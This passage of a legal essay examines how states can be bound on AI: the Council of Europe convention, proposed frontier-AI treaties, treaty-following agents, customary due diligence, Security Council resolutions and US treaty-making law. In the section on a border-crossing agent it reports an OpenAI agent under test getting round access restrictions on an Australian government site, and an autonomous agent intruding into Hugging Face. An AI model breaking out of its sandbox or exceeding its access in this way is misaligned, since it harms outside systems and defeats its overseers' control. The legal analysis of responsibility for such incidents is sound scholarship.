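But A could repeal the statute or cancel the invitation without wronging B. A treaty gives B a right to A's performance, and gives B's inspectors a right of access that A cannot withdraw whenever a visit is inconvenient. These rights matter mainly because B gives something up by holding back its own laboratories. B has more reason to do so if A owes it the same restraint than if A merely happens to have a similar law.

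### The Council of Europe convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first treaty devoted to AI and written to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part in the negotiations.

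Most of the convention's duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. These measures must keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, privacy and equality, and give people effective remedies. Parties must also have ways to identify and reduce risks, including testing systems before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but need not impose one. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

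National law almost entirely determines how a state carries out the convention. Article 1 accepts "legislative, administrative or other measures", so a state whose existing law is good enough may not need to change anything. The convention's principles apply directly to governments and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces declarations by the EU, which will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, and Ukraine, which has promised other appropriate measures without naming them. The news site Meta.mk reported that North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed this flexibility when his country signed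 in May 2026.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is generally exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train an unreleased model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP without putting its government in breach. Of the four clauses in the example agreement, only the third, on outside evaluation, has even a loose equivalent in the convention.

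SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as doubting that the obligations can be enforced effectively because they are so broad and full of caveats. That is a fair criticism of the general principles, since a government can nearly always point to some measure it has taken. It is less persuasive for the institutional duties, because a government that ignored them would plainly be in breach. Each party must set up or designate an independent and properly resourced body to oversee compliance, and must report on its implementation within two years of joining.

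The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The United States and the United Kingdom were among the first signatories, Irish Tech News reported, and there were 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026). China has not signed. But the Dutch log, last updated on 29 June 2026, lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

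The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. If the EU's is the only ratification so far, the convention needs four more, including three from members, and a fifth ratification in December 2026 would not bring it into force until April 2027. The convention is written as a binding treaty, but until it enters into force, a signatory such as the United States has at most an interim duty not to defeat its purpose.

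### The proposed treaties on frontier AI

Under proposals for frontier AI, states would make much more specific promises. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the proposals made since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and find that most regulate models above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals would reserve the largest permitted training runs for a single international laboratory.

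Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance for any development above a threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies several countries have set up to test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A third approach is a framework convention, which José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas examine in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). States first agree on general duties and a forum, then add detailed protocols later. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mostly required cooperation and research, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals. A state that joins the framework does not have to accept a protocol, so an early agreement on AI might attract many members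 before any of them accept a training cap.

The proposals combine duties that a government can perform itself with duties to control somebody else:

| Proposal | What the state itself must do | What it must make others do, usually by legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Refrain from training above the cap; register large chip clusters within 120 days; accept continuous monitoring; admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours | Stop laboratories from exceeding the cap; ban and punish certain research; protect whistleblowers from retaliation |
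| Scholefield and colleagues | Take part in the oversight system and accept the network's authority to pause development | Make developers undergo audits; make pause orders binding on them |
| Framework convention | Typically cooperate, report and attend meetings | Typically adopt general measures, with specific limits left to protocols |

Duties in the last column also bind the state. Scher and colleagues would require each party to create or empower an agency that can punish banned research, and to change its statutes where necessary. A state that failed to do so would be in breach even if nobody in its territory did banned research. By contrast, A can comply with Clause 1 of the example agreement without any statute, as long as no laboratory exceeds the cap.

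Governments have sometimes joined a treaty before passing the laws needed to implement it. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the country could not fully carry out its international duties concerning its chemical industry. A similar delay would be more serious under an AI treaty that gave states only 120 days to find and register their chips.

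The text by Scher and colleagues is clearly meant to be a treaty, since it refers to parties, entry into force and a right of withdrawal. But it has no articles on signature, ratification or the conditions for entry into force, so under the default rules it would take effect only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. It also does not provide for accession, the procedure by which a state joins a treaty that others have negotiated. Article 15 of the United Nations convention allows accession only if the treaty provides for it or the states concerned agree to it. This is a significant gap in a plan to start with the United States and China and then bring in nearly every other country. Lawyers could fill these gaps with a page of standard clauses, but deciding which states must ratify first would be a political choice.

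A harder problem is who decides whether a party has broken the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspected sites and rule on violations, but it could act only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries gather intelligence independently and by requiring continuous monitoring of declared sites. Under the general law of state responsibility, either country could still accuse the other of a breach without the Council's permission. Other parties would be in a weaker position, because the two Council members could jointly order measures against them.

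Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to affect countries that never join. The parties can validly promise each other not to sell chips to non-parties, but they cannot forbid a non-party to own chips. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates an obligation for a non-party only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. The same limit applies to the draft's most drastic provision, which would authorise parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence. The draft relies on the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but it is very doubtful that this right covers a danger that may still be some way off, and an agreement among the attackers does not expand it.

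Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, so the form its commitment would take is a separate question. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

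The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues depends on a different judgment, whether a model's risks are "unacceptable". They report that the science of testing AI models is immature, and that Britain's institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. A treaty that only required testing would leave a government free to let a laboratory continue after alarming results. Clause 3 of the example agreement has this defect because it requires an outside evaluation before release but does not require the model to pass. To give the network's pause power a clear legal basis, the treaty would have to specify who decides and who bears the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would make developers show that a model is safe. The opposite rule would let development continue until an institute could demonstrate danger, which might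 be too late given present tests.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a technical way for states to keep their promises using AI agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instructions. A treaty-following agent would generally obey the government that deploys it but refuse instructions that breach a designated treaty. If A used such an agent to operate a state computing centre, the agent would refuse to start a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP unless B had approved it.

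B might not have to watch every order that A gives. It could instead check that A's agents have the agreed design, although the paper accepts that serious technical problems remain. The paper calls the commitment "self-executing" because software would carry it out, which is unrelated to whether an American court may apply the treaty directly. The proposal does not cover agents that private companies deploy, so it would not by itself stop a private laboratory in A from exceeding the cap.

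Such agents need a valid treaty because their design does not create the duty they follow. Engineers could give an agent the text of the example agreement the day after negotiators finished it, but if A never consented to be bound, the agent's refusals would reflect only A's current choice of software, and A could change the software without wronging B. If the treaty was in force, the same change might well be a breach, particularly if A had promised to use such agents. The agent would also need information about which version was in force and whether any reservations applied.

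Human interpreters and the law of responsibility would still be needed alongside the agents. The paper considers having the agents apply the United Nations convention's rules of interpretation, or special rules backed by a body that can settle disputes. It also argues that an agent's acts should count as acts of the state that deploys it, without making the agent a legal person. If A's agent misread clause 1 and started a prohibited run, A could not then avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

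## International duties that need no new AI treaty

State C hosts laboratories from A and B but never joined their agreement, so the agreement's training cap does not bind it. C still has international duties about what happens on its territory. Customary international law binds states that never promised to follow it, and the United Nations Security Council can give orders to every UN member. These duties are the strongest evidence for the separate-source view because they don't depend on any new decision by C.

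### How custom forms

A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and do so because they accept it as law, an attitude lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Court of Justice applied both requirements in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept a seabed boundary equidistant from the coasts. Several pairs of states had drawn such lines. The Court required the practice to be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It found no evidence that the states drawing these lines had thought the law required them to.

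A cap on AI training is a long way from becoming customary law by that test. Governments that have developers test models or report incidents do so under their own statutes or voluntary schemes, not because they think they owe it to other states. The states with the largest AI laboratories would count as specially affected, so a cap that the United States and China ignored would have little chance of becoming custom.

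The *Fisheries* case (1951) shows how a persistent objector, a state that opposes a custom while it is forming, can avoid being bound by it. Britain argued that custom barred a country from drawing a line longer than ten miles across a bay. The Court found no such general rule, and added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The objection has to be clear, and other states have to know about it. A government could therefore announce now that it will accept no customary limit on AI training, but that would not release it from existing rules on dangerous activities of every kind.

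### From a smelter to a pulp mill

The most relevant of these older rules is the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces this duty to the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration, which treated a state's duty of care towards other states as a consequence of its sovereignty over territory.

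In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The victim had to prove the injury with "clear and convincing evidence". Canada was responsible even though a private company owned and ran the smelter.

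The International Court stated the duty more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, although it did not determine who laid them. It held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

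*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that a Finnish company had built on Uruguay's side of a river shared with Argentina. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Under this standard of due diligence, the state must make every reasonable effort, which includes adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against private operators, but it does not have to guarantee success. The Court found that Uruguay had not properly notified Argentina, as their river treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved its claims of pollution. The mill stayed open, and the only remedy was the Court's declaration that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify.

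### The 2025 climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion, requested by the General Assembly, on states' duties regarding climate change. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but governments and courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

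The Court held that the duty to prevent harm arises once there is a risk of significant harm, and becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct injuries, such as damage from the Trail fumes, and not a global process with millions of causes. For the climate, the standard is "stringent" because the risk is scientifically established.

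The Court also said that due diligence requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private companies. The state must seek out scientific information and assess risks, and notify and consult other states where that is necessary to prevent the harm. States with more resources have to do more. Under the precautionary approach, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay where damage could be serious or irreversible.

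Several governments also argued that the climate treaties had displaced general custom because they were careful compromises. The Court replied that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties intended that result. It found neither a conflict nor such an intention, so the treaties and custom both apply. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties probably meets its customary duties too, though this does not follow automatically. A state outside the treaties has the same customary duties and, if it does not cooperate in an equivalent way, has the full burden of showing that it meets them.

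This is hard to explain under the domestic-authority view. A country whose parliament rejected every climate treaty would still have the duty. Dworkin's theory might lead to the same result, but the Court relied on law that states had accepted, not on what makes a government legitimate. A defender can answer that the rule still comes from the will of states in general. That is true, but the country's own constitution does not supply the authority of other states' will.

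### Does the duty extend to AI?

The Court was writing about the environment, and legal scholars disagree about how far its reasoning applies to AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. The broad wording of *Corfu Channel* supports this view.

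The International Law Commission began a general study of due diligence in 2025 and has not yet settled the matter. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, warned against treating environmental law as a template for every other field. Environmental cases supply the most detailed practice, but he thinks some of their elements may be too specific to environmental law to apply elsewhere. He wants the Commission to compare fields first, and notes that an earlier International Law Association study group ended because it could not find a workable way to compare them.

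The choice of template matters because the rules for cyberspace are weaker. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts adopted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts online. States disagree about whether it reflects a binding duty. Under the experts' 2021 report, as UNIDIR explains, a state has knowledge if it is aware of the activity or another party has notified it in good faith, but it need not monitor everything on its networks. Under the climate opinion, by contrast, a state must actively look for information about the risk.

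If the cyber version of the duty governs AI, state C may wait until somebody complains about a laboratory. If the environmental version does, C has to find out what its largest data centres are being used for. The environmental version seems more suitable for frontier training, because very large training runs are few and depend on a small number of sites. Governments rejected general monitoring of the internet partly because there is so much traffic and so much of it is private.

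Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. One advantage of this argument is that it does not require a foreign victim, since a state owes the duty to its own residents.

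Druzin and colleagues make a stronger claim about precaution than the Court accepted four months later. The Court used precaution to interpret other duties and to decide how much care they require, not as a separate obligation. But it also held that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, which supports a narrower version of their argument. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A government can doubt that figure, but it would be hard to justify not looking into the danger at all.

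*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a related argument from the ban on genocide and from states' duty to protect civilians against killers who do not work for any government, a category that, according to the paper, would probably include AI systems. The duty to protect is the better basis because genocide requires intent to destroy a group, which would be absent if a model caused mass deaths by accident.

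### A dangerous training run in State C

If a laboratory uses a data centre in state C for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, *Lotus* lets C allow the run unless a rule of international law forbids it. To object, state B would have to rely on the duty to prevent harm.

B's first difficulty is foreseeability, because a training run would harm people abroad only if someone later stole or misused the model, or if it escaped its developers' control. B does not have to wait for harm to occur, since the duty covers risks, and a very severe harm can require precautions even when it is unlikely. But B cannot point to the kind of scientific agreement that made the climate standard so strict. The United Nations has created a panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and its findings could eventually make it harder for C to dispute the risk.

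B's argument about control is stronger. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, says the care a state owes depends partly on its control over the source of the risk and its capacity to act. A government that hosts the data centre has both. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, accepts that cloud companies have no general due-diligence duty under international law, but argues that states could fulfil their own duty by regulating them. Companies would have to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and cut off access in defined cases. This is the most practical proposal in the recent literature, because the companies can already see who is renting the chips.

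Proof is the greatest obstacle. According to Just Security, there is no credible way to verify claims about training runs or safety measures. *Corfu Channel* gives B some help, because the Court recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from obtaining direct evidence, and so let the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Satellite images and chip sales might prove that C has a very large data centre, but they would not show what the laboratory is training there or how carefully C has supervised it.

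Even with full evidence, B might lose. If C had assessed the run, required strong security and then approved it, C could reasonably say that it had exercised due diligence, even though the run was three times the size that A and B allow each other.

### An AI agent that crosses a border

An incident in 2026 shows how the duty would apply to an escaped agent. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in an internal test got round access restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual medical data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

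OpenAI is a private company, so its conduct is not automatically that of the United States. Australia would have to show that the American government had failed to take reasonable care. In June, the government could have argued that it had no notice of such a danger. That argument weakened on 16 July, when the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) recounts that an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Just Security objects that an agent's actions may be too unpredictable for a state to be responsible for them. But a government only has to foresee the general type of harm, and it can now foresee that an agent under test may break into outside systems.

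The Australian breach may also have been too minor to count as significant harm. Australia's reported response focused on the company. The prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and a taskforce is examining whether anyone broke Australian criminal law. Customary international law develops partly through the claims governments make against each other, so a formal legal claim against the United States would have been better evidence that states accept such a duty.

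Causation matters mainly for compensation. According to a Völkerrechtsblog commentary on the climate opinion, a state can breach its duty of prevention without proof that it caused harm. To obtain compensation, the victim must establish a sufficiently direct and certain link between the state's failure and the loss. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, identifies the opacity of machine-learning systems as a new legal difficulty. This opacity would be a serious problem if the claim depended on why the agent acted as it did. But in a claim about due diligence, it matters more whether a reasonable rule, such as a requirement to isolate agents during tests, would have prevented the intrusion.

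eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. This gap in national law would not excuse a government under international law. If the government knew about the gap, its failure to legislate could be evidence of a lack of care.

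Sometimes an agent will escape even though the government took every reasonable precaution. The state has then done nothing wrong, and the victim may have to bear the loss. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) draws models for AI from the arrangements for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, including liability without fault and shared compensation funds. States would have to create such schemes by treaty or statute.

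### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can impose duties without waiting for a practice to develop. Its authority comes from a treaty, the United Nations Charter. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII allows the Council to identify a threat to international peace and order measures in response. An order on AI would therefore bind C without any new promise, but only because C accepted the Charter when it joined the UN. The Council's power supports the separate-source view less clearly than custom does.

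In April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network that sold Pakistani nuclear technology abroad, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. Chatham House notes that the Council had described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to international peace, which let it impose binding rules. The resolution forbids all states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to adopt "appropriate effective laws" against such groups and to control weapons and related materials at home. The Acronym Institute regards the paragraphs setting out these three duties as legally binding and the rest of the resolution as politically binding.

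Many governments objected to the method, because the Council usually responds to particular conflicts and here it was making general rules for the whole world, with no end date. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes an open debate on 22 April that involved over a third of the United Nations' members. India warned that the Council was taking on a legislative role that the Charter had not given it. The defenders' best answer is that the Charter does not confine threats to peace to particular crises, and that the resolution lets each state write its own laws through its national procedures. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and more than 180 states have since reported on their compliance. That has largely settled whether the resolution is valid, though the complaint remains that the Council's fifteen members made law for nearly two hundred states.

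Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design biological weapons. Just Security cites a finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse. A state that put such a tool on its control list would arguably have to keep it from non-state groups. The resolution does not cover general-purpose training runs unless they have a similar connection to biological weapons.

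A new resolution could order every state to license large training runs. It could even cap their size and send inspectors. In 1991, the Council prohibited Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and required it to admit weapons inspectors. But Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had no veto. A Chapter VII decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could block a cap on itself. If both agreed on a cap, and no other permanent member objected, they could use the Council to extend it to C. India's complaint would then have even more force, because the two states with the leading laboratories would have written the rule for everyone else.

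### The four clauses without a treaty

Customary international law would require some of what the example agreement contains even if A and B had never signed it. Clause 4, on serious incidents, has the closest equivalent in custom. In *Corfu Channel* the Court found that Albania had almost two hours to warn the British ships and should have done so. Custom can therefore require notice much sooner than 24 hours when the danger is immediate, but it sets no deadline for less urgent incidents.

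Customary international law also requires states to assess the risk of activities that might seriously damage the environment abroad. If that rule extends to AI, it overlaps with clause 3. But each state decides in its own law what an assessment must include, so C could let a laboratory test its own model. Clause 3 requires an outside evaluator.

Existing duties overlap less with clause 2. A state may have to notify its neighbours about a particular dangerous project, but it does not have to declare every large data centre, most of which endanger nobody. Custom also gives B no right to inspect.

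Customary law does not contain the number in clause 1. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal did set hourly limits on sulphur dioxide, but only because the United States and Canada had asked it, in a convention, to prescribe controls. The 1.5°C target in the Court's climate opinion also came from a treaty, the Paris Agreement. According to that opinion, states must make good-faith efforts at collective action on the climate, but they need not conclude a treaty. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, therefore proposes a narrow binding agreement for systems above a threshold of compute and capability. The proposal is modelled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national regulators.

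A cap that other states had adopted could still affect C. The Court counts international standards, including non-binding ones, as evidence of what due diligence requires. If most states with large data centres observed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, C would have to explain why a run three times that size was safe. A good explanation might be enough for C, but A would still need B's approval under clause 1.

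## Who may commit a country: the domestic law of making agreements

A treaty on AI binds a state only if someone with the power to commit that state agrees to it, whereas customary law and the Security Council can bind a state without any new decision by its government. Other states can usually rely on the signature of a president or foreign minister, but those officials must still obey their own constitution, and constitutions differ in how much a government may promise without its legislature's approval.

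### Four American routes

The US Constitution describes only one way for the federal government to make an international agreement, the Article II treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the President must accept before ratifying. The Constitution suggests that other kinds of agreement exist, since it forbids states to make any "treaty" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents.

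A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, so it needs majorities in both houses instead of the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, though Senate debate rules often raise the threshold there to 60 votes in practice. Congress can approve a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), or authorise agreements in advance. The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute site that has posted part of the institute's draft restatement of foreign relations law, traces the practice to 1792, when Congress let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign postmasters. Mulligan cites a recent example, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorises data-sharing agreements with certain governments.

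A sole executive agreement relies only on the President's own constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one.

The most disputed agreements are those that the government can carry out under existing statutes, although no statute authorises it to make them. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury on this basis in 2013. Supporters accept such an agreement if the President already has the power to implement it, it requires no change in domestic law, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. Critics reply that the Constitution, a statute or an earlier treaty must authorise the promise itself. They are right that the power to carry out an agreement differs from the power to make one. An official who can restrict exports can normally relax the restrictions next year, but loses that freedom by making a binding promise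 to another country to keep them.

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether some subjects require a Senate treaty, and no court has settled the question. When opponents of NAFTA claimed that it required one, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political matter for Congress and the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concludes that Congress may authorise the President to change even an arms control treaty by executive agreement. The closest precedent for a training cap is a five-year American–Soviet freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, which Congress approved by joint resolution in 1972, without a Senate treaty.

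### The decline of the Senate treaty

According to The ALI Adviser, the United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. In slides for the Midcoast Forum, a foreign-affairs group in Maine, Jack Goldsmith counted another 388 treaties and 6,172 executive agreements from then to 2016, so treaties made up about 6 per cent of the agreements in that period.

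Treaties have since become rare in absolute terms too. The Senate approved just over 15 a year on average between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. Goldsmith counted 60 treaties in 1997–98 and three in 2021–22. In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's running list, *Treaties*, contained only one treaty for the Congress that began in January 2025. It covers legal assistance in criminal cases with the United Arab Emirates, and its entry is dated six days before President Biden left office.

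Congress usually has some role in executive agreements. A study cited in The ALI Adviser found that 88.3 per cent of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on statutes, and only 5.5 per cent solely on the President's authority. But many of those statutes authorised agreements in advance, so Congress never voted on the text of the agreements themselves. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements are now overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements.

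Scholefield and colleagues report that some experts think governments cannot ratify and implement an AI treaty in the short to medium term, and would work through existing institutions instead. The Senate's record supports that pessimism about Article II treaties, but it is weaker evidence against a congressional-executive agreement, which 34 senators could not block by themselves.

### When the President acts alone

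In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now use as the main test of presidential power. He distinguished three situations:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the President's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
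- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances.
- If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb" and prevails only where the Constitution leaves Congress no say.

Courts have sometimes treated Congress's silence as acquiescence in a president's claim of power, according to *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (Sokol 2025).

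*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the main example. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States promised to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an arbitration tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company suing for about $3.4 million, challenged the President's power to suspend its lawsuit. The Supreme Court found a statute that let the President release frozen Iranian assets, but none that let him suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had long settled such claims by agreement and Congress had accepted the practice. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow.

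In 1953, a federal appeals court took a stricter view of an agreement on trade. The State Department had agreed with Canada to keep Canadian potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, to protect domestic prices. The court refused to enforce the agreement, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the court may not have needed this reasoning, because the government had also ignored a procedure Congress had set for such imports.

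A training cap looks more like the potato agreement than the hostage agreement. It would restrict what American companies do with their own computers. Congress has broad power over that subject, and presidents have no long practice of limiting private research by agreement. A president who imposed the cap alone would be in Jackson's "zone of twilight" at best.

The position could be worse if the cap covered military models. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* prohibits any action under any act of Congress that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. It is unsettled whether a trained model is an armament. A president could also argue that the prohibition covers only action taken under a statute, and not an agreement based on the Constitution alone. That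 reading fits the words, but it would leave the President without statutory support, and a court might still treat the provision as a sign of what Congress wanted.

### From an agreement to enforceable law

Even a treaty the Senate has approved may not be enforceable in American courts. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death although officials had not told him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review his case and about fifty others. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

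The US Supreme Court ruled for Texas. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation to follow the judgment. But it interpreted the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that the President could not turn that promise into domestic law by himself, because making law is the job of Congress. Congress had not passed the necessary statute when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

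The method of approving an AI agreement doesn't determine whether a court will apply its text. But a congressional-executive agreement is easier to implement, because Congress can approve it and change domestic law in the same act. Congress's fast-track procedure for trade agreements, which expired in 2021, worked this way. Using the same method for an AI agreement would avoid a period in which the country had a duty that its officials could not yet perform.

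A treaty can also widen Congress's power. Lower federal courts had ruled that a 1913 statute protecting migratory birds regulated a matter that belonged to the individual US states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new statute to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), reasoning that Congress could pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.

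Some judges want to limit this doctrine. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn to her thumb. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but most of the justices avoided the constitutional question by deciding that Congress would have to say clearly that it meant to reach such a local crime. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have gone further and rejected the rule in *Missouri v. Holland*.

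Congress would hardly need that rule for AI, because it already has power over interstate and foreign commerce, and chips, cloud services and models are sold across state lines and abroad. *Bond* matters more for how the statute is drafted. Courts would be much more likely to narrow a statute that only copied the words "serious incidents" from clause 4 than one that defined the incidents and the companies covered.

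### What the President must tell Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after one of its subcommittees discovered military agreements that the executive branch had made without Congress's knowledge. The original act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it entered into force.

Since amendments took effect in September 2023, the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* has required the Secretary of State to report to Congress every month on agreements that officials have signed or otherwise concluded, even if they are not yet in force. The report must describe the legal authority for each agreement and explain any reliance on the President's own powers. The Secretary must also publish the text and the legal authority, usually within 120 days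 of the agreement's entry into force.

The act now also covers a non-binding text if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. It exempts non-binding texts made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This is a large gap for AI, since an undisclosed understanding about military models or spying on data centres could fall within it.

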